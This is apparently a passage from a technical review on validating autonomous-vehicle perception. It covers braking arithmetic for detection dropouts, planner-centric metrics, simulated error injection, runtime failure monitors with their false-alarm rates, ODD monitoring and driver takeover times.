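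Timing allows a stricter test, because a model can't infer from general knowledge about roads when a particular stretch of roadworks begins. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) describes a system that uses a vision-language model to recognize roadworks and adjust a car's speed. The timing of the system's first warning differed from the human label by a median of 1.3 seconds, but a few much larger errors raised the average to 2.7 seconds. At 90 km/h, a car travels 33 metres in 1.3 seconds and 68 metres in 2.7 seconds. The average error for the moment of entering the work zone was 4.7 seconds.

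To keep small fluctuations in its score from causing flicker, the system also uses two thresholds. It switches to a new state when the score passes 0.7 and switches back only when the score falls below 0.45. Even so, with a margin of one second either way, it caught 43 percent of the labeled state changes, and only 19 percent of the changes it reported matched a labeled one. Some of the error arises because people disagree about exactly where a work zone begins. A delay of a second or two is acceptable for an advisory speed limit, but a car approaching a stopped truck at 130 km/h covers 47 metres in 1.3 seconds.

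## Simulation and test-track experiments: which perception errors cause collisions

Missing a parked car behind the vehicle lowers average precision as much as missing a stopped truck ahead, although only the second can cause a fatal crash. To find out which errors are dangerous, researchers have to test perception together with planning and braking, usually in a simulator and sometimes on a test track.

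### One second without the truck

Suppose the car at 130 km/h could detect the broken-down truck from 150 metres away, but its network misses the truck for a moment. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate how hard a car must brake after such a delay. For an object moving at constant speed, or standing still, the formula is

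*a* = *v*² / (2(*R* − *vt*)),

where *v* is the speed at which the car closes in on the object, *R* is the distance at which the car finally detects it, and *t* is the delay before the brakes act. The table uses a delay of half a second.

| Length of dropout | Distance left at detection | Braking needed | Result of braking at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 m | 4.9 m/s² | stops 23 m before the truck |
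| 0.5 s | 132 m | 5.7 m/s² | stops 5 m before the truck |
| 1 s | 114 m | 6.8 m/s² | hits the truck at 45 km/h |
| 2 s | 78 m | 10.9 m/s² | hits the truck at 87 km/h |

The last row requires harder braking than most cars can manage, even on a dry road. If the tracker takes another quarter of a second to confirm the truck, the half-second dropout also ends in a collision, with an impact speed of 24 km/h. But a one-second dropout that begins 300 metres from the truck is harmless, because the car can still stop with gentle braking of 2.7 m/s². A one-second dropout at 150 metres also has little effect if the car is travelling at 50 km/h.

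Kaul and colleagues applied this reasoning to the errors of real detectors on two public collections of recorded drives. For a missed object, they calculated the hardest braking the object would have required at any moment. For a ghost, they added up the speed the car would have lost by braking for it. Between 65 and 93 percent of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. One notable error was a ghost about 20 metres ahead that lasted 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by 26 km/h in total.

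These figures come from recordings, in which the car's movements are fixed. In one example, a detector missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, but the braking needed never exceeded 2.4 m/s² because the recorded car had slowed and stopped along with the vehicle ahead. A car relying on that detector might have kept going, and the braking needed would have risen much further.

### Which objects a car has to perceive

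Another approach is to decide in advance which objects could matter, whatever planner the car uses. Mori, Storms and Peters (2023), in *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories*, call an object relevant if it could change the set of safe paths open to the car. They assume the worst about everything uncertain. When the car follows another vehicle, for example, the vehicle ahead may brake as hard as the road allows, and the car itself may accelerate until its reaction time is over. The vehicle ahead is irrelevant only if the gap is larger than

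*v*₁*t* + ½*at*² + (*v*₁ + *at*)²/(2*b*) − *v*₂²/(2*a*),

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of the car and the vehicle ahead, *t* is the reaction time, *a* is the greatest possible acceleration or braking (10 m/s²) and *b* is the braking the car can count on (7 m/s², even on a wet road). With a reaction time of half a second and both vehicles at 130 km/h, the limit is 75 metres. If the vehicle ahead is standing still, it is 140 metres.

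Similar formulas cover oncoming vehicles, merging and traffic behind. A fast car approaching from behind may be relevant, unlike a parked one, because German traffic law forbids obstructing it unnecessarily. Mori and colleagues illustrated the method on drone recordings of German motorways and found the results plausible, but left proper validation for later.

The method gives testers a defensible list of the objects on which to score a network. It tends to include too many because it ignores lanes and assumes that the car can accelerate as hard as it can brake. It also classifies each object only as relevant or not, so it doesn't show how accurately the car must locate a relevant object or how long it can fail to detect it.

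### How far the plan changes

A planner-centric metric measures an error by its effect on the car's plan. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, introduced the best-known one, planning KL-divergence or PKL. They trained a neural network on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths to predict where a car will go over roughly the next four seconds, given a map and the surrounding objects. The network divides the area around the car into squares 30 centimetres wide and gives each a probability. To score a detector, they run this planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and compare the two sets of probabilities:

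PKL = Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)),

where *P* is the plan based on the true objects, *Q* is the plan based on the detected ones, and the sum runs over all squares and moments.

Suppose there are only two plans, braking and driving on. The planner gives braking a probability of 0.9 with the truck in its input and 0.05 without it. The PKL is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.95), or about 2.4. Removing a parked car behind the vehicle leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the PKL is zero.

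PKL penalized missed vehicles more heavily when they were close or fast, although nobody had programmed it to. Philion and colleagues also showed people scenes where PKL and the standard scores ranked detectors differently, and people agreed with PKL's ranking 79 percent of the time. This is evidence that PKL matches human intuition, but it doesn't show that PKL predicts crashes.

*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) found that PKL and average precision broadly agree but diverge in dense traffic, at intersections, at higher speeds, in rain and at night. For one detector, average precision was 0.49 when the car stood still and 0.51 when it was moving slowly, while PKL rose tenfold, from 0.13 to 1.35. Some of that rise may come from the planner, which has no route and so can't determine whether the car is about to turn left or right at an intersection.

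A change of plan can also be harmless or even helpful. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) analyzes a planner that picks the action with the highest expected benefit. Suppose braking scores 1,000 points higher than driving on if a truck is there and 1 point lower if the lane is clear. The planner should brake whenever the probability of a truck exceeds about 0.001. An error that lowers this probability from 0.9 to 0.4 doesn't change the decision, but one that lowers it from 0.002 to 0.0005 makes the car drive on. An error that raises the probability can make the car brake, which is right if the truck exists. PKL measures how much the plan changed, but not whether it got better or worse.

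### Injecting errors into simulated drives

In closed-loop simulation, the car's later position depends on its earlier actions, so a test can show whether a changed plan ends in a crash. Realistic camera and lidar data are difficult to simulate, and many studies leave the sensors out. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with a perception error model, a statistical description of a detector's mistakes. The researchers fit the model by comparing detections with ground truth on real recordings. During the simulation, the model takes the list of objects actually present, deletes or shifts some of them, and passes the altered list to the driving software. Piazzoni and colleagues used it to compare camera, lidar and combined set-ups.

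Because misses tend to come in runs, the model has to reproduce how long the runs last as well as how common misses are. Suppose a detector misses an object in 10 percent of frames overall, but after a miss the next frame is also a miss 90 percent of the time. The average run then lasts ten frames, or half a second at 20 frames per second, and about one run in seven lasts a second or more. In the example above, a one-second run makes the car hit the truck at 45 km/h instead of stopping.

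Researchers can also choose which errors to add, to see which kinds are worst. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) simulated a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights while five vehicles with right of way approached at up to 54 km/h. They ran the scene 9,661 times with added errors and 8,695 times without, and about 1% of the runs without added errors ended in a collision.

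| Injected error | Odds of a collision, compared with no injected error |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 times |
| Blind region | 4.9 times |
| Objects rotated around the car | 2.5 times |
| Ghost vehicle | 2.2 times |
| Delayed information | 1.8 times |
| Wrong distance to the intersection | 1.5 times (could be chance) |

These averages combine very different effects. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect on collisions, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Rotating the objects 25 degrees to the right raised the odds sevenfold, while rotating them to the left made no clear difference. Errors in perceiving the first crossing vehicle raised the odds sixfold, but the same errors for the third vehicle cut them to a quarter, presumably because of when that vehicle arrived. A table of dangerous error types for one intersection therefore can't simply be applied to another.

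The experiment probably understates the harm of an actual miss. In many runs, the software decided randomly at the start whether to activate the error, with a probability as low as 1 percent, and the averages include the runs without the error. The smallest distance between the vehicles shrank by 1.6 metres even when the probability of an error was 1 percent, nearly as much as at 50 percent. Such rare errors are unlikely to explain that, so the injection software may have changed the simulation in some other way. The collision counts look more trustworthy because they rose clearly only at probabilities of 10 percent and above.

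Motorway driving leaves less time to recover. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, simulated cars following another vehicle never collided while perception worked. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3 percent of the runs ended in a collision. The crashes happened after the vehicle reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and braked about 0.6 seconds late. Ghost objects caused emergency braking in 41.8 percent of the motorway runs, and most of these ghosts lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Requiring an object to persist before the car brakes would filter out many of them but also delay braking for a real vehicle that had just reappeared. The controllers were deliberately simple, and one that remembered the lost vehicle would do better.

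### The smallest error that causes a crash

Random errors may never produce the combination that causes a collision, so Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for it in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*. They first ran each simulated scene with perfect perception, then hid one vehicle at a time from the planner for the whole run to find which ones the car would hit. For each of those, they repeatedly halved the interval to find the shortest dropout that still caused a collision. Finally, a random search replaced missed detections with slightly inaccurate ones and kept each change that improved the detection score and still ended in a collision.

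The experiments covered two planners in five scenes. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, the search for perception errors that cause a collision ended with one missed detection and 389 correct ones. The average position error was 6 centimetres and the average heading error about 2 degrees. The car crashed even though the nuScenes detection score was 0.98 out of 1, higher than almost all the scores a leading detector achieved on real recordings. Collisions were harder to cause when the car was following a vehicle in the same lane, where the best-scoring failure needed 148 missed detections and scored 0.81.

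Before the search, Sadeghi and colleagues had tuned the system until it survived 100 random samples of typical errors in each scene. By the rule of three, 100 clean runs support only a failure rate below 3 percent, so the failures they found later are consistent with that result. Small random changes to the errors usually made the crash disappear while the detection score stayed high, which suggests that any single combination of errors that causes a crash is very unlikely on the road. Nobody knows how many such combinations exist, and Sadeghi and colleagues state that they can't calculate the total probability. The search is therefore better suited to finding weaknesses in a planner than to estimating how often it will crash.

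### Do offline scores predict driving?

Developers could skip most of the simulation if a detector's score on recorded data reliably predicted how well a car drives with it in closed loop. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested whether such scores do so, using 16 lidar detectors in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They ran each detector with the same tracker and planner on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

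| Offline score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Change in the end point of the planned path | 0.70 | 0.65 |

These results are strong evidence that average precision can be useful for assessing safety. They also count against relying on planner-centric scores alone, although the comparison did not include PKL. Giving nearby objects more weight in average precision raised its correlation with collisions to 0.96.

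The correlations may be higher than a developer would see in practice. Half of the detectors were versions saved midway through training, which widened the range of quality and made the detectors easier to rank. Schreier and colleagues also calculated the offline scores from the same simulated drives in which the collisions happened, whereas a developer would want to predict collisions from other recordings. Even a high correlation shows only that the scores rank detectors well, which is consistent with the left-turn crash at a score of 0.98, because a detector that is better on average can still fail in one critical second.

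*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) addresses the same problem with a score based on simple constraints on each detected box, and checks the score against collision rates in closed-loop simulation. As Kaul and colleagues describe it, the box must cover the whole object as seen from the car, so a slightly oversized box scores higher than one that leaves out the corner of a truck.

For end-to-end systems, which may produce no list of objects, offline tests usually compare the network's steering or path with that of an expert driver. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested how well such measures predict the driving score of 82 variants of one driving network in CARLA. The best existing measure had a correlation of 0.61, and two measures designed for this purpose reached only 0.22 and 0.56. Giving more weight to errors where the network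 was uncertain raised the correlation to 0.69. One cause of the gap between offline results and driving performance is that small deviations add up. A car that drifts slightly off the expert's path soon faces views that the recording doesn't contain.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for newer systems. Across seven of them, the distance between the planned path and the reference path in the test data had no clear relation to the driving score. Across eight, a newer offline score based on collisions, lane departures and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score. But its progress component predicted the driving score much better (0.83) than its collision component did (0.45). The system with the best safety marks ranked only fifth in driving. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to penalties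 for slow driving, but the benchmark version they used for this comparison scores slow driving separately, so the cause is uncertain.

The driving score is a doubtful measure of safety. In this benchmark, hitting a pedestrian halves a route's score. A car that completes the route but hits one pedestrian gets 50 points, the same as a car that breaks no rules but stops halfway. For validating perception, the number and severity of collisions are more informative than the combined score.

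### Cubes on a railway line

No list of test objects, such as cars, pedestrians and deer, is complete. In *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, Schäfer and Cichon (2025) of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology replace the list with plain cubes of different sizes. They tested a simulated shunting locomotive, which, like a car, has to stop for anything in its path. They narrowed the operational domain to a micro-ODD of one route through a freight yard in Munich, in sunshine, between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. The locomotive's software finds obstacles without a neural network. It groups lidar points into clusters and stops the locomotive if a cluster lies on the track.

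They divided the route into four sections, each with more switches and neighboring tracks than the last, and derived eight variations. They ran each variation seven times, once without a cube and six times with cubes 0.5 to 3 metres wide, for a total of 56 runs. The main outcome was whether the locomotive crashed or stopped safely.

The software detected cubes smaller than 2 metres, detected those of around 2 metres only intermittently, and missed larger ones, including one roughly the size of a freight wagon. The default settings of the clustering program caused these failures. The locomotive also stopped for cubes on the neighbouring track, because its map used only 27 points for 1.5 kilometres of track and put the curves in the wrong place.

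A tester with a list of typical obstacles might have tried a person and a suitcase and found nothing wrong. Varying a single dimension step by step exposed the failure in a few dozen runs, each with a clear result. But the software under test responds to shape and position, and testers can vary both with a cube. A camera network also responds to color, texture and context, so a plain cube could be an unrealistically easy or hard test. For a car, the method would best suit the simple guards discussed earlier, which only have to detect that something solid is in the way.

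### Production cars on a test track

A simulated failure is convincing only if the simulation resembles the real road in the ways that affect the failure. Error injection depends on the injected errors being realistic, and simulated sensor data may lack the glare or reflections that cause a real network to make mistakes. Simulated fog was a poor guide to real fog in the comparison described earlier. Aich and colleagues note that CARLA doesn't simulate brick roads or potholes, and they repeated their tests with small remote-controlled vehicles. On one course in those repeated tests, their new measure predicted the driving score less well than a simple average of the errors did.

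Tests with real cars avoid this problem. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings describes driving several recent models towards an inflatable dummy on a track at 40 mph (64 km/h), with the automation on and no hands on the wheel. At that speed, a car needs about 36 metres to stop, including half a second of delay. After a couple of hundred runs, she concluded that one driver-assistance system on the market "cannot reliably detect a pedestrian". She doesn't name the system or say how often it failed. The system relies on a supervising driver, so the result doesn't directly apply to Level 3 cars, but it shows that a system can reach customers with a weakness that a track test can expose.

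Track tests are much better at showing that a system is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. If a car hits the dummy in 20 of 200 runs, it almost certainly has a problem. If it hits the dummy in none of them, the rule of three only puts the failure rate below about 1.5 percent with 95 percent confidence, and only for that dummy, speed and track.

Even that figure assumes independent runs. Suppose testers use five cars of the same model on five days and make eight runs with each car on each day. The sun, the temperature and the alignment of a particular car's camera may affect all eight runs in the same way. If the correlation between them is 0.5, each group of eight carries about as much information as 1.8 independent runs, so the 200 runs are equivalent to about 44. If none of them failed, the results would then support an upper bound of about 7 percent on the failure rate. More runs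 with the same cars on the same days would hardly lower that bound, so the testers would need more cars and more days.

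## Experiments on self-monitoring: whether the car can tell that it is misperceiving

A track test can reveal that a car sometimes fails to detect a pedestrian, but a Level 3 car has to detect such failures itself, while driving, before it can request a takeover. Software built to do this is called a runtime monitor. Its usefulness depends on what share of failures it detects (the *d* in the earlier formula for silent failures), how often it raises a false alarm, and how much warning it gives.

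### Why rare failures make false alarms a problem

Suppose perception goes dangerously wrong once in 1,000 hours, and a monitor checks it ten times a second. That makes 36 million checks for each failure. If one check in a million raises a false alarm, there are 36 false alarms for each real failure. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

*d* / (*d* + *fN*),

where *f* is the false alarm rate per check and *N* is the number of checks per failure. Even if the monitor detects every failure, only one alarm in 37 is real.

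For someone who drives an hour a day, this means one needless takeover request a month, which may be tolerable. But the driver will learn that the alarms are nearly always false. Better perception raises the proportion of false alarms, because there are fewer real failures to detect. If failures occur only once in 10,000 hours and the monitor stays the same, there are 360 false alarms for each true one.

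One remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. Successive frames are alike, so false alarms cluster, and two in a row are much more common than they would be if false alarms were independent. If half of all false alarms are followed by another at the next check, the 36 false alarms form about 18 separate runs, of which one in 16 lasts for at least five checks. Requiring five alarms in a row would then leave about one false alarm per real failure. The four extra checks take 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 14 metres.

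If a false alarm has a 90 percent chance of continuing from one check to the next, for example because a reflection stays in view, the same rule only reduces the number of separate false alarms from 3.6 to 2.4. It can also delay real alarms by more than 0.4 seconds. A monitor that independently flags a real failure in 80 percent of checks needs an average of about ten checks, or about a second, to produce five flags in a row.

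A more efficient rule adds up the evidence from recent checks instead of demanding an unbroken run. In the classical theory of change detection, the delay is then roughly

ln(*T*) / *D* checks,

where *T* is the average number of checks between false alarms and *D* measures how much evidence each check provides. For one false alarm in 10,000 hours and a *D* of 1, the delay is about 20 checks, or two seconds. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 2.3 checks, provided that each check brings new evidence. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) applies this theory to predictions of where other road users will go. Such predictions are unusually easy to monitor, because the car can soon compare them with the path that the other vehicle took. A vehicle missing from the local model has no predicted path to compare.

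Measured false alarm rates can be far higher than one per million checks. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) tested acoustic detection of hazards approaching out of sight. The basic version detected every approach, on average 2.29 seconds before the hazard came into view, but raised 350 false alarms per hour. Requiring the signal to persist cut false alarms to 185 per hour but lowered the detection rate to 88 percent. An improved decision rule kept the detection rate at 88 percent and cut false alarms to 107 per hour, with 1.69 seconds of warning. That last false alarm rate is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 19 to 214, because the recordings without a hazard totaled only about six minutes.

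### Confidence and calibration

The simplest monitor uses the scores that the detection network already produces. For this to work, the scores should be calibrated, which means that of all detections with a score of 0.8, about 80 percent are correct. To measure calibration, engineers sort detections into groups by score and calculate

calibration error = Σ (share of detections in the group) × |accuracy − average score|.

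If half the detections have an average confidence score of 0.9 but are right only 70 percent of the time, and the other half are perfectly calibrated, the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Developers can often reduce this error by rescaling the scores on held-out data, but the correction may not hold in conditions missing from those data. Another method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network several times with some of its neurons randomly switched off and uses the spread of the answers as a measure of uncertainty.

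Calibration concerns only the boxes that the network reports, and a missed truck may have no box and therefore no score. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, measured how often CenterPoint, the lidar detector described earlier, missed road users on recorded drives. They counted a frame as a failure if the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. This happened in 918 of 6,019 frames.

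Each monitor's score is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen failure as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good frame. A perfect monitor scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. A monitor based on the detector's highest confidence score reached 0.436, worse than chance, probably because frames in which the detector misses an object tend to contain more objects, and at least one of them usually gets a high confidence score.

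### Patterns inside the network over time

Yatbaz and colleagues' own monitor, TRIM, uses the detector's internal activity instead. It calculates five statistics, including the mean and the maximum, for each channel of selected layers. A small second network takes these statistics from four successive frames, covering 1.5 seconds, and estimates the probability of a miss. TRIM reached an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 for the same monitor using a single frame.

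| Share of failures detected | Share of good frames that raise a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

When the monitor detects 80 percent of failures, nearly four out of five of its alarms are false, even though failures are common in this test. The proportion would be higher if failures were rarer. The test counts every miss in the corridor, including those that would not affect the car's driving, so a monitor for dangerous misses alone might do better or worse. Yatbaz and colleagues present TRIM as one signal among several, not as a standalone alarm.

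Another version, trained to predict failures in later frames, had an AUROC of 0.697 for half a second ahead and 0.668 for 2.5 seconds. These scores may partly reflect failures already under way rather than early warning, because an object that the detector is missing now will often still be missing half a second later. Even a true warning of 2.5 seconds would be much shorter than the usual ten-second takeover period, so it would be more useful for slowing the car than for handing control to the driver.

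### Unfamiliar inputs

Other monitors measure how far an input lies from the training data. They record the network's internal response to each training example, then compare the response to each new input with the closest recorded ones. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, and it rests on the assumption that networks fail on unfamiliar inputs.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tested whether detecting unfamiliar images is enough to catch a classifier's errors by simulating a perfect detector of such images. The tests paired two types of image classifier with 27 sets of images containing new kinds of object, altered conditions or deliberate attacks. Even with new kinds of object, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7 percent of the classifiers' errors, because those errors occurred on familiar images. It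 missed more with altered conditions. It would also raise many needless alarms. One classifier still got 80 percent of moderately brightened images right, so rejecting all of them would discard four correct answers for each error.

The 7 percent depends on the mix of images in the test. Suppose 1 percent of frames on a real road are unfamiliar, and the network gets all of those wrong, plus 1 percent of the familiar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would then miss about half of the errors.

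Real detectors of unfamiliar inputs can do much worse. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) used everyday photographs to test whether monitors could predict when a detection network would miss a person. Three such detectors had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.55, barely better than chance.

### Disagreement between sensors or networks

Zimmermann and colleagues got much better results by adding another network, DINO, which had learned from images without human labels. Their monitor converts the internal responses of DINO and the detection network into two lists of 64 numbers. Training makes the lists similar when the detection network finds everyone in the image and different when it misses someone. The AUROC rose to 0.93. With the monitor set to reject 5 percent of good images, the detection network found 84.5 percent of the people in the images that the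 monitor accepted, compared with 64.3 percent in all the images. The test used separate photographs, so it did not measure how early the monitor could warn of a failure. Running DINO as well also adds considerable computing time.

A car can also compare what its sensors detect. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that compares a list of objects from a camera with one from a lidar device. The monitor calculates a safety zone from the car's speed and steering, discards objects outside it, and checks whether the remaining ones match in class, size and distance. The monitor reports an inconsistency if an object has no match.

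The method was tested on a stationary one-eighth-scale model car in three scenes. When only the lidar channel detected a wooden dummy inside the safety zone, the monitor reported the inconsistency. It correctly ignored the same disagreement outside the zone, and it accepted a traffic light that both channels detected. This shows that the logic works, but three scenes are too few to estimate a detection rate or a false alarm rate. By design, the monitor also reports no problem when neither channel detects anything, whether the road is clear or both have missed a truck.

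### Maps and physical limits

Some checks need no second perception system. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier monitor that flags objects with abnormal sizes or positions, labels that flip between frames, and objects that suddenly disappear. Such checks need little computation and are easy to explain but, like other consistency checks, can't find an object that the network missed.

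A map can supply some of the missing ground truth. Suppose a network normally detects 95 percent of the road signs on the map, and then misses three in a row. If the misses were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 8,000 sets of three signs, so fog or a dirty lens is a more likely explanation. The car could then slow down before it missed anything important. However, the car can run this check only when it passes mapped signs, and the check doesn't directly test whether the network can detect objects that aren't on the map, such as a broken-down truck.

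### Leaving the operational domain

An ODD monitor checks whether the car is still within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in. Some of these checks have measurable detection rates. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives an example in which half of all uses outside the ODD happen because the car has left Germany. A location check detects 99 percent of these, so it detects 49.5 percent of all uses outside the ODD. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs have no comparable figure, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the ODD.

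Weather and visibility are harder to judge than location. The monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* learns fuzzy rules, which allow a scene to belong partly to several categories. It sorted street images into ten groups by weather, type of road, time of day and image quality, and learned whether a camera network was reliable in each group. The rules are readable enough to include in a written ODD, and the researchers excluded the two groups marked unreliable from theirs.

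They then tested several monitors on images within that ODD. They counted a failure as hazardous if the network missed a car in the area directly ahead. The percentages below are calculated from their published results.

| Monitor | Hazardous failures detected | Images flagged needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 3% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
| Simple probability model | 38% | 39% |
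| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| Random alarms | 40% | 43% |

The fuzzy monitor detected none of the hazardous failures in this test, although the paper concludes that it can improve safety with little downside. The neural network's 85 percent detection rate is close to chance, since random alarms on 77 percent of images would be expected to catch about 77 percent of the failures. With only about a dozen hazardous failures in the test, small differences between the monitors mean little. The researchers argue that restricting the ODD had left little for a monitor to improve. But the perception system still missed a car directly ahead in about one image in 200, and general conditions such as weather and brightness evidently weren't enough to identify those images.

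*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) starts from the causes of accidents instead. For a car that parks itself, it traces a collision back to conditions such as fog, low light, a wet surface and high speed. It connects these conditions in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each factor has a probability that depends on its causes. The network also includes the detector's uncertainty, measured with Monte Carlo dropout, and the quality of the training and test data. As the car measures the current conditions, the network uses Bayes' theorem to update the probability that detection is adequate.

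This approach can account for combinations of conditions, such as speed being more dangerous in fog. But experts supply the initial probabilities, and the demonstration in the CARLA simulator includes no detection or false alarm rates. Some of the ODD limits learned from simulation also contradict each other. In the same light and fog, one rule excludes all speeds above 44 km/h, while another allows speeds above 57 km/h if the rain isn't too heavy. A safety engineer would have to resolve such conflicts before a car could use the rules.

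Vision-language models might recognize conditions that nobody has trained a special detector for. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on 2,320 images of 232 road features and conditions, including weather, worn markings and unusual signs. Given a plain list of possible labels, GPT-4o identified the intended feature in 40 percent of images. Detailed instructions, divided among five specialist roles, raised this to 73 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached 73 percent. Each image had only one label, so the test could not measure false alarms.

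On a separate collection of street images with broader categories, GPT-4o detected 92 percent of the labeled features, and 82 percent of its detections were correct. Gemini detected 98 percent, but only 71 percent of its detections were correct. In ODD monitoring, a false detection could cause a needless stop. Ünal and colleagues consider a detection rate of 73 percent too low for a car to rely on alone, but useful for checking routes in advance. Newer models may do better. The best method requires about 25,000 tokens of instructions and five requests per image. It would be hard to run ten times a second, but weather rarely changes fast enough to require that.

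Tesla's customers already drive cars with a monitor for poor visibility, part of the driver-assistance system Tesla markets as Full Self-Driving. NHTSA (2026) is investigating whether this monitor fails to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. An update by Tesla might have prevented only three of the nine, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. The monitor's detection rate can't be calculated from the crashes alone, because that would also require a count of the times it worked. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for more information, including whether drivers get enough time to respond.

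### Shared blind spots

A monitor is useful only if it works when the perception network fails. If a pale truck against a pale sky gives a camera network almost nothing to detect, a monitor that uses the same image or the network's response to it also has little evidence of the error. Training the monitor on recorded failures helps it catch similar ones, but a new kind of failure may be unlike anything the monitor or the network was trained on.

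Some evidence suggests that monitors share the blind spots of the networks they monitor. When Zimmermann and colleagues moved from ordinary photographs to unusual images, including drawings and bad weather, their monitor's AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.80. On the bad-weather images, using the monitor to reject images raised the share of people found in the remaining ones only from 66 to 71 percent. The monitor therefore helped least in conditions where a car would need it more. Aslam and colleagues' two channels use different sensors but the same type of detection network, and both take their distances from the same lidar device. Both channels could therefore miss an object that this type of network does not recognize.

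But the overlap is incomplete. TRIM predicted misses better than the detector's confidence scores did, so the detector's internal activity contains information about its failures that the scores do not. The early and middle layers were the most useful, with an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.637 for a later layer. Zimmermann and colleagues' score of 0.93 on ordinary photographs is stronger evidence that a monitor can detect many of a network's misses. A monitor using DINO alone did much worse than the combination, but it is less clear how much of the combination's success comes from DINO, because the published comparisons don't include a monitor trained in the same way on the detection network alone.

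Researchers in aviation are trying to examine more directly what a network bases its answer on. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes rejecting an answer if the internal features needed to produce it are absent, even when the image looks normal and the network is confident. This suits a landing aircraft, which always has a runway to find. On a road, there is usually no truck to detect, so the absence of truck features does not by itself indicate an error.

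Engineers can measure how far the blind spots overlap, but only with many failures. By the rule of three, showing that a monitor misses at most 1 percent of failures requires it to detect 300 independent failures without missing any. At one failure per 1,000 hours, that takes 300,000 hours of driving with ground truth, or about four months for 100 cars driving day and night. If perception improves to one failure per 100,000 hours, the same fleet would need 34 years. Simulated failures are quicker to collect but cover only the kinds someone has thought of. As Guérin and colleagues point out, the inputs a monitor should reject also depend on the particular network, so each retraining can change what the monitor has to detect.

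## Experiments with drivers: whether a person can take over in time

At Level 3, even a monitor that noticed every perception failure would help only if the driver could take over before the failure caused harm. Researchers mostly study this in driving simulators. A participant sits in a mock-up car that drives itself, and often does another task, until the car issues a takeover request or stops driving correctly without warning. The researchers record how long the participant takes to react, how well they drive afterwards and whether they crash.

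### How long a requested takeover takes

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on takeovers. They define takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way down. In one analysis in their review, the average across 520 cases from the literature was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for individual cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most drivers respond quickly but a few take far longer, so a car that allowed only the average time would not give the slow ones enough.

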